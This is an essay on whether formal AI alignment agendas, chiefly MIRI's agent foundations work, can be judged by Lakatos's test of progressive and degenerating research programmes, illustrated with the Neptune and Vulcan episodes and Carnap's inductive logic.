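# Progressive and degenerating research programmes as a test for formal AI alignment agendas

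## What formal alignment agendas are and why they are hard to judge

A formal alignment agenda is a line of research aimed at making AI systems safe through mathematical theories of agents, reasoning or learning. It produces definitions and theorems about idealised systems, and AI safety researchers have argued for more than a decade about how much these help. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a philosopher of mathematics and science, proposed a test for research whose worth is disputed. A research programme is progressive if its changes over time predict or solve something new, and degenerating if they only explain away problems.

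### Agents, utility functions and priors

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames alignment as the question of how to create agents that act in line with their user's intentions. Most people who work on alignment use existing models. They train one, look at what it does and adjust the training. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, the research group Arb Research roughly estimated this workforce at more than 500 full-time staff. The formal agendas are much smaller, and their researchers begin with questions that engineers can mostly ignore, such as what an agent is and what it would mean for one to reason well.

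In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The standard mathematical description consists of a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number (higher for outcomes the agent prefers), and a prior, which is the probability the agent gives to each way the world might be before it sees any evidence. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest average utility, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

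Take a delivery robot that can drive through a tunnel or go round by the ring road. Its utility function gives 10 to a prompt delivery, 7 to a late one and 0 to none at all. The ring road always means a late delivery. The tunnel means a prompt one if it is open, but if it is closed the robot gets stuck and delivers nothing. The robot's prior gives the tunnel an 80% chance of being open:

- tunnel: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
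- ring road: 1 × 7 = 7

So the robot takes the tunnel. A robot with the same goals but a prior of 60% would value the tunnel at only 6 and go the other way.

The sum is easy because someone has already listed the possible worlds, their probabilities and the scores. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) asks where these come from when an agent faces the whole of reality. Ray Solomonoff gave a partial answer in 1964. His idealised reasoner receives the world as a stream of bits and has to predict the next one. The possible worlds are all the computer programs that could be producing the stream, the prior favours simpler programs, and the score depends on how well the reasoner predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to get AIXI, an idealised agent that does about as well as possible across all those worlds.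 No computer can run Solomonoff's reasoner or AIXI exactly.

Both also place the agent outside its world, connected to it only by inputs and outputs. A real machine runs on hardware that is part of the world, so it has to reason about a world that contains it. Soares and Fallenstein could not say which programs count as worlds containing a given agent, or what a sensible prior over those worlds would be. Goals raise a related difficulty. Suppose an agent is meant to make as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means a certain arrangement of atoms, and its model of the world is a computer program. There has to be some way to locate the atoms in that program. If the program models quantum physics, it may contain nothing that matches the atoms in the goal.

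### How agent foundations began

These questions come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which published its first research agenda at the end of 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the agenda and six supporting papers, on subjects including decision theory, corrigibility (how to build an agent that accepts correction) and logical uncertainty (how to assign reasonable degrees of belief to mathematical statements one has not yet proved). In 2016 MIRI retitled the overview paper to distinguish this agenda from another it was about to pursue, and "agent foundations" became the name of the field.

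Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing alone could never justify trust in a system smarter than its makers. They cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search program, tasked with making an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have found that solution. To be confident in a powerful system, they wanted to know precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why that particular system should solve it. The second question has to wait until someone builds the system, but the first is theoretical, and they thought work on it could start at once.

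Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the ends. Nobody can search the full tree, but Shannon's solution explains what a practical chess program is meant to approximate. MIRI hoped to find a similar ideal solution for general intelligence. The comparison is generous, because everybody already agreed on the rules of chess and on what counts as winning, and no such agreement exists about agency. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that application sometimes comes before theory, and that by starting early they risked doing work that would prove irrelevant, but they thought that making no preparations was the greater risk.

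Four years later, in *2018 update*, MIRI's Nate Soares (2018) described the aim differently, as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that the solutions were never meant to say directly how to build an aligned system. His example is infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0, and in 1700 even the best mathematicians had no good reply. Georg Cantor later supplied one by treating two collections as the same size if their members pair off one to one. Adding eight members to an endless list then leaves its size unchanged, and subtraction of infinite sizes has no single answer. A student today can learn this in an afternoon. Soares wanted similarly clear definitions for words like "optimization" and "aiming", which he said he could not yet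 explain without some nonsense creeping in.

The field remains small. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for about 35 places at a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The organiser, Iliad, also runs a broader meeting on mathematical approaches to alignment, and expected 150 to 200 people at the one in Berkeley that August. The review by Arb Research lists several neighbouring agendas under their own headings. Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators want a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs and specifies what it means for two of them to be aligned. John Wentworth, Sam Eisenstat and others want a theory of how a system learns concepts and when one system's concepts translate into another's. Jacob Hilton and colleagues, whose work the review links to ARC Theory, try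 to predict properties of a neural network's outputs at least as accurately as one could by running it on many samples. Dellago, one of the organisers of the Carnegie Mellon conference, has announced a newer effort, AIXI Labs, which will use Hutter's idealised agent to sharpen the case that superintelligence is dangerous and to prototype countermeasures.

### Why the work is hard to judge

MIRI wrote its agenda for machines that did not exist. An early commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* at LessWrong, the web forum where much of this research appears, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability itself. In their experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The capable systems that did arrive are large trained neural networks, whose design draws little on any theory of agency. In 2026 an early contributor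 to agent foundations, replying to Richard Ngo's retrospective *What just happened*, said that the field has little connection to the alignment of the AIs that companies are now developing, and called it an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy. This is one person's view, but an early contributor has reason to speak well of the field.

A proof can also be correct without being useful. We can prove that the delivery robot above, given its prior and its utility function, picks the better route. But the theorem doesn't help with a trained network if nobody can say whether the network has a prior or a utility function, or where in its billions of parameters to look for them. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made this kind of complaint in 2017. Rice and Manheim (2022) report in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence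 Safety* that he pointed out that Solomonoff's reasoner and AIXI are similar in kind to MIRI's work and do not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

How damaging that is depends on what the research is for, and its defenders have given different answers. Rice and Manheim call the link between this work and safer AI "vague", and separate four arguments for it:

- **Incidental utility.** The work sheds some light on safety questions, whether or not it is the best use of anyone's time.
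- **Deconfusion.** Nobody can align advanced AI while confused about agency, and clearer concepts would help even without an exact theory.
- **Precise specification.** A theory of rationality can be exact enough for people to build at least one aligned system from the ground up.
- **Prediction.** A theory can be exact enough to say roughly what any agent will do, including one that came out of opaque machine learning.

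What counts as success differs greatly between these goals. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty gives what Soares calls a clue about why people say "probably" when they talk about unproved mathematics. Someone who wants deconfusion can count that as a success, but it barely helps to predict what a neural network will do. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for the prediction goal, although critics seem to have ascribed it to the institute. Wentworth does hold it, and he compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the underlying physics but lets people predict things they could not work out from first principles. A critic and a defender can therefore agree about every theorem and still disagree about whether the field has achieved anything.

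Some critics think the exact theory does not exist. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Rice and Manheim cite, expects MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to support further layers of reasoning. A commenter on *What just happened* similarly told Ngo that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that only looks messy because nobody understands it yet. He is right, but that difficulty is also a reason not to assume that intelligence has a simple theory. A field can look the same for a long time whether or not a great simple theory will eventually be found, and his examples all come from fields where one was.

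Researchers often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who described mature sciences as working within shared paradigms. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by the agent foundations group Dovetail, defines it as the lack of any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though researchers do broadly agree on the problems they want a paradigm for. Asked how far alignment was from the right paradigm, Wentworth guessed "maybe 3" paradigms, according to *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, and he did not count his own approach as a good one yet. Because researchers dispute the standards for judging results, a newcomer can't check a result against them as they could in an established science. In 2018, Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would see the institute's new work as of academic interest only, and he said that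 the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments with weak support from demonstrations. MIRI's staff had long-term models of which small feats indicate progress, but an outsider without those models has to take their word for it.

### Lakatos's vocabulary in the alignment debate

Some critics have turned to Karl Popper's older criterion, which asks whether any observation could refute a theory. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise arguments that AI will destroy the world as unfalsifiable. Popper's criterion is a fair test of a forecast but doesn't suit a theorem, which no observation could refute. Lakatos revised the criterion to consider how a whole series of theories develops, so his test at least has something to examine in a field that produces mathematics. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) points out that, in his earlier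 writing, he meant the test for live disputes as well as for the history of science. Researchers who use artificial neural networks as models of the brain have already applied it to their own field. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) reviews that field's successes and controversies to see whether it still generates new predictions, some of which experiments bear out, or keeps confirming very similar ideas.

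The borrowing has been looser in alignment. The most explicit case seems to be a post submitted to LessWrong in 2026, which treats the shifting definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a symptom of a degenerating programme. According to the post, AGI before 2020 meant human-level ability across all cognitive domains. Researchers at Google DeepMind then proposed graded levels of capability, which the author accepts as a progressive step because it implied measurable improvements still to come. The author sees the later definitions as retreats. OpenAI tied the term to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and by 2026 a commentary in *Nature* argued that AGI had already arrived, using a definition that left out embodiment and autonomy.

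The post deserves little weight. LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against text that relies on language models, and its chronology is doubtful, since OpenAI had put its economic definition in its charter in 2018. The definitions also come from rival companies and academics, who may not share the central commitments that would make them one programme in Lakatos's sense. Even a sound version of the argument would apply only to definitions of AGI and not to the mathematical agendas, because theorems about agents do not change when a company redefines the term. No published work seems to have systematically applied Lakatos's test to those agendas.

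## How Lakatos's test works in empirical science

Popper's rule was that scientists should name in advance an observation that would make them give up a theory, and give it up if they made that observation. Good scientists often break this rule. Copernicus's 1543 theory that the Earth orbits the Sun implied that the nearest stars should shift slightly against more distant ones over the course of a year. Nobody detected such a shift until 1838. By then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers had long treated the Earth's motion as an established fact. Similarly, when Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone in the field knew that it gave the wrong motion for the Moon.

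Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, sided with the astronomers. He thought every theory is "born refuted" because some known fact always contradicts it, so anyone who applied the rule strictly would have to throw out all of science. He looked instead at whether the repairs scientists make after a failed prediction lead to discoveries or only remove the conflict with the evidence.

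Popper allowed exceptions to the rule that refuted theories should be eliminated. He accepted that scientists could rescue a theory with an extra assumption if it made the theory more testable, and he granted that people who drop a theory at the first sign of trouble never find out what it can do. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, dealt with this by distinguishing three versions of Popper: a crude one invented by commentators, a real one who wanted refuted theories eliminated, and a better one who cared about the growth of knowledge. Popper objected to being divided this way. Lakatos kept the concern with growth and dropped the elimination rule.

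### A prediction fails

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and within a few decades it was drifting from its calculated path. By the mid-1840s the error was around two arcminutes, about a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. That is too small to notice with the naked eye, but astronomers could measure positions much more accurately.

Their calculation started from Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. These four laws are the hard core of the Newtonian programme; call them C. Nobody can work out from C alone where Uranus will be tonight. Astronomers also needed a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, B₁, about the masses and positions of the Sun and the known planets, the bending of light in the Earth's atmosphere, the workings of the telescope, and the absence of anything else that pulled on Uranus. The argument then goes:

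1. If C and B₁ are both true, Uranus will be at a certain point in the sky on a certain night.
2. Uranus is somewhere else.
3. So C and B₁ are not both true.

Logic alone can't show where the fault lay. It could have been in the law of gravitation, and George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wondered whether the law held so far from the Sun. Most Newtonians looked for the fault in the belt. When something goes wrong, researchers change B and leave C alone, a policy Lakatos calls the negative heuristic of a programme. Their decision to protect C doesn't make it any more certain.

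The protective belt contains more assumptions than anyone can list. Lakatos describes it as a list of premises that ends in "etc.", and scientists discover the unlisted ones when they look for what to blame for a failed prediction. An astronomer in 1800 would hardly have bothered to list "there is no large planet beyond Uranus" as an assumption.

The protective belt also includes theories about instruments and measurements, so scientists sometimes revise a supposed fact instead of the theory it contradicts. Newton made no observations himself, but he corrected those of John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, by accounting for the refraction of light in the atmosphere, and Flamsteed accepted the correction. In 1815, the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, with hydrogen as 1, but careful chemists kept getting 35.5 for chlorine. Their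 measurements were accurate, but they had wrongly assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which behave alike in chemical reactions, and physicists learned to tell them apart only in the twentieth century.

### What to change next

If researchers could change anything in the belt, in any order, they could always find some way to make the numbers fit. In a good programme they have some idea of what to do next before anything has gone wrong. This is the positive heuristic. Lakatos illustrates it with the sequence of models that Newton worked through:

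- one point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like Sun
- a Sun and planet that both go round their common centre of gravity, because Newton's third law does not allow the Sun to stay still
- several planets, which the Sun attracts but which do not attract each other
- balls in place of points
- spinning, wobbling balls
- planets that pull on one another
- planets that bulge

Hardly any of these steps came from an observation. Newton knew that each early model was false, and he knew roughly what would replace it. He started to look anxiously at the data only when he reached the planets' pull on one another. Lakatos admits that he is tidying up history to show its logic. He says, for example, that the mathematics of balls delayed Newton's *Principia* by more than a decade, while the philosopher Hans Reichenbach blamed a wrong figure for the size of the Earth.

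The sequence explains why Newtonians looked for another planet when Uranus deviated from its predicted path. Once their model included the planets' pull on one another, an undiscovered planet could explain the deviation.

### Neptune

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier replaced B₁ with B₂, which included a planet beyond Uranus. He used the errors in Uranus's predicted path to calculate where the planet would have to be. C and B₂ together then gave the right path for Uranus, but this counted for little, because he had chosen the new planet's mass and orbit to produce that result. They also implied that a telescope pointed at a particular patch of sky would show a planet. On 23 September, Johann Galle in Berlin looked there and found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted spot.

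Lakatos calls a change to a theory theoretically progressive if the new theory keeps what the old one got right and also predicts something new. He calls it empirically progressive if observers then confirm some of the new predictions, even if others turn out to be false. Le Verrier, for example, predicted that Neptune would be about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and it is actually about 30 times as far. Adding the planet was still progressive in both senses.

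The prediction has to be of a novel fact, which in Lakatos's original version meant one that rival theories make unlikely or rule out, or that nobody had thought of. Predicting that a dropped stone would fall earned Newtonians no credit. His favourite success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, though he greatly exaggerated its precision by claiming that Halley calculated the time to the minute. Halley predicted the year, 1758, and a much more laborious calculation by Alexis Clairaut was still about a month out when the comet passed the Sun in March 1759. The prediction was still impressive, because no rival theory could predict when a comet would come back. It also shows that a programme can progress without an anomaly to repair.

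A programme degenerates if its changes stop predicting anything new, or if the new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's main example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained this afterwards. Lakatos had once been a committed Stalinist in Hungary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that Soviet Marxism would fail. Marxism is therefore a poor check on whether the criterion works, though his motive is no objection to the criterion itself.

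### Vulcan

Mercury is a better check because the same astronomer, Le Verrier, tried the same kind of explanation there and it failed. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 574 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets accounts for all but about 43 of these. In 1859 Le Verrier, who calculated the remainder as 38, suggested that it was caused by undiscovered matter inside Mercury's orbit, perhaps a single planet. The supposed planet was soon named Vulcan.

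Le Verrier's Vulcan hypothesis deserved the same grade as his Neptune hypothesis when he proposed it. He had again kept C and changed the list of bodies in the solar system, as the positive heuristic suggested, which again gave observers something new to look for. If anything, the case for Vulcan was stronger, since the method had already worked once.

For a while, observers seemed to have confirmed the planet's existence. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, reported that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him and calculated an orbit. Two American astronomers reported unknown objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878. But nobody could find the planet again, and by 1908 photographs taken during several eclipses had made it very unlikely that any body large enough to explain Mercury's motion was there. So the empirical grade is open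 to revision, because observation reports can be as wrong as theories.

Lakatos used to tell his students an invented story of this type. A planet strays from its Newtonian path, so a physicist proposes a hidden planet. Astronomers can't find it, so he proposes a cloud of cosmic dust that hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes a magnetic field that disturbed the satellite's instruments. Lakatos's collected papers give the story two endings. In the first, nothing turns up and everyone forgets the matter. Some thirty pages later, he cites the same story as a model of progress, in which observers eventually confirm every prediction. The physicist makes the same decisions in both versions, and when he makes them he can't know whether observers will confirm his predictions.

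Lakatos's standard for a whole programme allows some predictions to fail. He wanted every change to predict something new, but he asked for confirmation only "every now and then". The failure to find Vulcan was therefore not enough to condemn the Newtonian programme, which had a long list of successes elsewhere. Lakatos set no deadline for the next success, an omission that his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend thought fatal.

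Lakatos held that scientists should count a theory as falsified only when they have a better one. The replacement must explain what the old theory explained, predict things the old theory made unlikely or impossible, and have some of those predictions confirmed. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, met these conditions. For most planetary motion it gives almost the same answers as Newton's theory, and it also accounts for the 43 arcseconds a century in the shift of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain without an extra planet. It implied that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a Newtonian calculation gives, and observers of the 1919 eclipse reported results close to Einstein's figure.

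### When an old fact counts as new

Most physicists regard the explanation of Mercury's orbit as one of the great successes of Einstein's theory, but it doesn't count as a success under Lakatos's original definition, because astronomers had known about the problem for more than half a century. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts* (1988), describes how Lakatos wavered over such cases and sometimes also gave credit for a new explanation of an old fact. That standard is far too generous, because almost any new theory redescribes old facts in its own terms and so "explains" them in a new way.

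Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed a solution in 1973, which Lakatos accepted. Under it, a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory was built to solve. John Worrall later summarized the rule as "one can't use the same fact twice", first to construct a theory and then to support it. Le Verrier used the errors in Uranus's path to calculate where the new planet was, so they did not support his hypothesis, but Galle's observation did. Similarly, Mercury's 43 arcseconds could not support the Vulcan hypothesis. They could support Einstein's theory because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he designed it to solve other problems and the result for Mercury was an unintended by-product.

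Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the effect for an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds, which was one reason he was dissatisfied with that version. So if novelty depends on what the inventor was trying to explain, Mercury's orbit probably doesn't count as novel.

Alan Musgrave had already objected in 1974 that Zahar's definition made the merits of a theory depend on biography. Two scientists could arrive at the same theory by different routes and get different amounts of support from the same facts. Carrier adds that the biography is often impossible to settle. Historians have traced Lavoisier's theory of combustion to his interest in effervescence, acids, gases and the weight that metals gain when heated. Each account removes a different fact from the evidence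 for the theory, and we should not have to wait for historians to agree before judging whether Lavoisier had good evidence for oxygen.

In 1978, Worrall answered by looking at the programme's heuristic instead of the scientist's motives. He asked whether researchers could have reached the theory from the programme's own principles or needed the fact to get there. This version handles Mercury well. Einstein wanted equations that take the same form in every system of coordinates and that agree with Newton's where gravity is weak. The equations he found had no adjustable number that he could have set to produce Mercury's 43 arcseconds, however badly he may have wanted that result.

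Carrier objects that Worrall and Zahar had worked the idea out in detail only for a few types of case, such as the adjustment of a parameter, and that a purely logical version leaves most interesting cases undecided. He proposes that an explanation is acceptable if the hypothesis also explains at least one further, independent fact that the rival theory either gets wrong or does not cover. Einstein's theory also passes this test, because it explains the bending of starlight. Worrall's version seems the most useful for most purposes, because it at least directs attention to something that other people can inspect.

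The encyclopedia concedes that Zahar's amendment might itself look ad hoc, which is the fault the test is meant to detect. Lakatos and Zahar used the amendment in their joint paper on the Copernican revolution to argue that Copernicus's programme had support from the beginning, because the apparent backward loops of the planets follow directly from a moving Earth. Carrier doubts that this fits the history, because astronomers did not adopt Copernicus's view in large numbers until someone had observed the phases of Venus, which was a new fact in the test's original sense.

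### Three ways for a change to be ad hoc

Scientists use "ad hoc" as a general term of abuse for repairs they dislike. Lakatos and Zahar gave it three definite meanings. A change to the belt is ad hoc if:

- it has no new content
- it has new content, but observers have confirmed none of it
- it does not follow from the programme's positive heuristic

If Le Verrier had said only that something unknown was disturbing Uranus, he would have removed the contradiction without giving astronomers anything to look for. That hypothesis would have been ad hoc because it had no new content. The Vulcan hypothesis had plenty of new content, but it is also ad hoc because none of that content was confirmed.

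Lakatos brought in the heuristic to close a loophole in his definitions of progress. If new content is all that matters, a Newtonian can add an unrelated claim to the theory, such as the depth of a particular lake, and call the result progress when a measurement confirms it. Lakatos concluded that an addition has to be connected to the rest of the theory by more than the word "and", and the heuristic supplies that connection. For example, an astronomer could fit a wavy curve to past errors in the predicted positions of Uranus and add it to the tables as a correction. The curve predicts where Uranus will be next year, and it might be right for a few years. But the Newtonian heuristic is to explain motions by forces between bodies, and the correction identifies no body or force that would cause the errors.

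A real proposal to explain Mercury's orbit has a similar fault. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He chose the new exponent to fit Mercury's orbit, and nothing in Newton's programme gave a reason for it. The change did have new content, since it also affected the Moon's predicted orbit, and later calculations of the Moon's motion ruled it out. Strictly speaking, Hall had changed the programme's hard core, so his idea belongs to a rival programme.

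The following classification of the planetary cases applies Lakatos and Zahar's definitions, but they did not publish it.

| Change | New content | Confirmed | Follows from Newton's heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet beyond Uranus (1846) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planet inside Mercury's orbit (1859) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gravity with exponent 2.00000016 (1894) | Yes | No | No |
| "Something unknown disturbs Uranus" (invented) | No | No | Only loosely |
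| Curve fitted to Uranus's errors (invented) | Yes | Perhaps for a while | No |

Philosophers still disagree about what makes a hypothesis ad hoc. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler reviews the common view that such hypotheses lack independent empirical support and the view that the label is subjective, then defends an account based on coherence. His account seems closest in spirit to Lakatos's requirement about the heuristic.

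### Which parts need observations

Lakatos says that logical analysis can show at once whether a change has new content, but that confirming this content may take an indefinite time. On the day Le Verrier finished his calculation, a colleague could have verified on paper that C and B₂ implied something that C and B₁ did not. Only confirming the prediction required a telescope. Logic alone cannot show that a fact is novel, though. That also requires knowing what the rival theories predict and, after Zahar's amendment, how researchers arrived at the theory.

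The requirement that changes follow from the programme's heuristic can also be checked without observations. One compares a change with the programme's earlier guidance on what to work on and how, so the test works for a sequence of definitions and theorems as well as for a sequence of planetary models. For example, one can ask whether a mathematician's new axiom follows from the ideas that motivated the old ones or was added only to block a counterexample. The comparison takes judgement, because a heuristic is never fully written down. Researchers can also easily cheat by rewriting the guidance afterwards, so the fairest evidence is what they said they would do before the trouble appeared.

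New content is harder to carry over to mathematics, because Lakatos measured the content of a scientific theory by the observations it rules out.

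## Earlier verdicts on formal theories of rationality

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos seems to have applied the idea of degeneration to a philosophical programme before he applied it to a scientific one. That programme was inductive logic, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and several co-workers developed from the 1940s onwards, and it predicted no observations. Carnap wanted exact rules for how far evidence supports a claim, so his subject overlaps with that of the formal alignment agendas. Ray Solomonoff, who described the idealised predictor of bits in 1964, had studied under him in Chicago. Economists later had a similar argument about general equilibrium theory, which describes ideal agents who trade with one another.

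### What Carnap wanted

Deductive logic can tell us whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Carnap wanted a logic for weaker support, which would give a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly some evidence favours a hypothesis. He started with an artificial language that has names for individuals and words for their properties. A function m gives every sentence of the language a weight, and the support that evidence e lends to a hypothesis h is

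m(h and e) / m(e)

This is the ordinary formula for conditional probability, so its results depend entirely on the choice of m. Carnap used axioms to narrow the choice. One of them, exchangeability, requires that swapping the names of individuals never changes a weight, so the order of the observations makes no difference.

In 1950 he tentatively proposed a single m. By 1952 he had a whole family of them, which differ in a number λ that measures how slowly the reasoner learns from experience. Suppose each trial of some kind either succeeds or fails, and s of the first n trials succeeded. The probability that the next one succeeds is then

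(s + λ/2) / (n + λ)

After ten successes in ten trials, a reasoner with λ = 2 expects another success with probability 11/12, or about 92%. With λ = 20, the probability is about 67%. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 50%, and in that limit the reasoner learns nothing from the trials.

### The zero-probability anomaly

The case λ = 2 is much older than Carnap. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived it in the 1770s by assuming that the unknown chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the chance is x, a run of n successes has probability xⁿ, and the average of xⁿ over all the possible values of x is 1/(n + 1). For a run of n + m successes the average is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the probability of the longer run by that of the shorter one gives the probability that, after n successes and no failures, the next m trials all succeed:

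(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With ten successes so far, the probability that the next thousand trials all succeed is 11/1,011, or about 1%. More evidence raises this probability, but only if the number of future trials is finite.

| Successes so far | Next trial succeeds | Next 1,000 all succeed | All future trials succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.7% | 1.1% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 0 |

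The zeros in the last column are the anomaly. A law of nature covers every case, past and future, and if there are infinitely many cases, m grows without limit and the probability of the law is zero. A law that has passed a million tests then has the same probability as a law that has failed one. Every other finite λ above zero gives the same result, and with λ = 0 the reasoner is certain of the law after a single success.

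Popper often raised this objection. Carnap replied that people who use a law rarely need a probability for the law itself. An engineer who relies on a law of mechanics needs it to hold for this bridge, or for the bridges she will build in her lifetime, not everywhere in the universe. If 10,000 similar bridges have stood, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 99.99% that the next one will stand and 99% that the next hundred all will. Carnap called the probability that a law holds in the next case the law's "instance confirmation". He had developed this substitute for the probability of the law itself by 1945, when he first presented the programme.

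Instance confirmation works well for engineers but is a poor measure of whether a law is true. Popper pointed out that a law that fails in every second case would have an instance confirmation of about one half, even though its first failure refuted it.

### Lakatos's charge

In July 1965 Lakatos helped organise a conference in London where Carnap's inductive logic was a main subject. The common view was that Carnap had won his long argument with Popper, whose supposed refutations had failed. According to the Encyclopedia, Lakatos accepted these facts and looked for a way to reverse the verdict. That motive is a reason for some suspicion, as it was with Marxism.

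Lakatos makes his argument in *Changes in the problem of inductive logic*, a long essay published in the 1968 conference proceedings and reprinted in his collected papers in 1978. Researchers often end up solving a different problem from the one they set out to solve, which Lakatos calls a problem-shift. The shift is progressive if the new problem is more interesting than the old one and degenerating if it is less interesting. In the extreme case, researchers solve only problems they created while working on the original one. Such a programme can look very healthy to the people in it, because they always have puzzles to solve and they solve them, but nobody asks what has become of the original problem.

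Applying this standard requires no observations, so Lakatos could use it to judge a logic. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, reconstructs his case from the essay and from unpublished letters. As Lakatos told it, Carnap wanted to find intuitively true axioms and a perfect language for expressing every scientific theory, so that he could judge how rational it is to believe any theory on the evidence. But major scientific advances change both the language of science and people's views about which facts support which claims, so someone would have to revise Carnap's system after every such advance. Lakatos thought Carnap ended up offering only a way to keep one's beliefs consistent with each other, and wrote that "the abdication of the inductive judge is complete". According to the Encyclopedia, Carnap began with how facts support scientific theories and ended with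 technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

Carnap saw an early draft, which did not yet contain the charge of degeneration, and asked Lakatos to leave the essay out of the proceedings. Carnap never answered it in print.

### Hintikka's repair

By 1966 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, who had a paper in the same conference volume as Lakatos, had found systems in which laws have positive probability. Carnap had built everything up from predictions about single cases, whereas Hintikka began by dividing the probability among statements about which kinds of individual exist. In the example of the trials there are three such statements: all trials succeed, all fail, or some succeed and some fail. The first is the universal law, so it has a positive probability before the first trial.

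A number α controls how large that probability is. In one of the simplest of Hintikka's systems, the probability of the law after n successes and no failures is

(n + 1) / (n + α + 2)

After ten successes this probability is 92% if α = 0, 50% if α = 10 and 1.1% if α = 1,000. For any fixed α it approaches 100% as the successes accumulate, and only an infinite α brings back Carnap's zero. Laplace's rule gives the same formula for the probability that the next α + 1 trials all succeed. Choosing α therefore amounts to deciding how many future cases the law must hold for, which explains how the repair avoids Carnap's zero. The difficulty now lies in that choice, because the logic does not determine which α is right.

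In 1976 Hintikka and Ilkka Niiniluoto traced laws' zero probabilities to one of Carnap's axioms. Under that axiom, the probability that the next individual is of a certain kind depends only on how many individuals the reasoner has observed and how many of them were of that kind. If this probability can also depend on how many different kinds the reasoner has observed, laws can have positive probability.

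This repair does well when tested against the definitions of an ad hoc change, though neither Lakatos nor Hintikka seems to have tested it that way. The fault was in the protective belt, and removing it left intact the central idea of measuring support by a function on sentences. The repair also added something new, since the reasoner can now learn laws as well as predict cases. It fits the positive heuristic too, because Groves records that in 1945 Carnap had general laws on his list of things to capture. The main doubt is whether Carnap's programme should get the credit, since Hintikka belonged to a Finnish school that, on Niiniluoto's account, developed largely on its own.

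Solomonoff's prior avoids the anomaly too. Marcus Hutter noted in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that a program that prints "success" forever is short, so the corresponding law starts with a positive probability. MIRI's later theory of logical induction also gives a positive probability, in the limit, to any universal statement that nobody could disprove.

### Groves's defence, and what survives

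Groves goes further than Hintikka and defends Carnap's own programme. His thesis argues that it was progressive by Lakatos's standards, and his 2016 article is titled *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken*.

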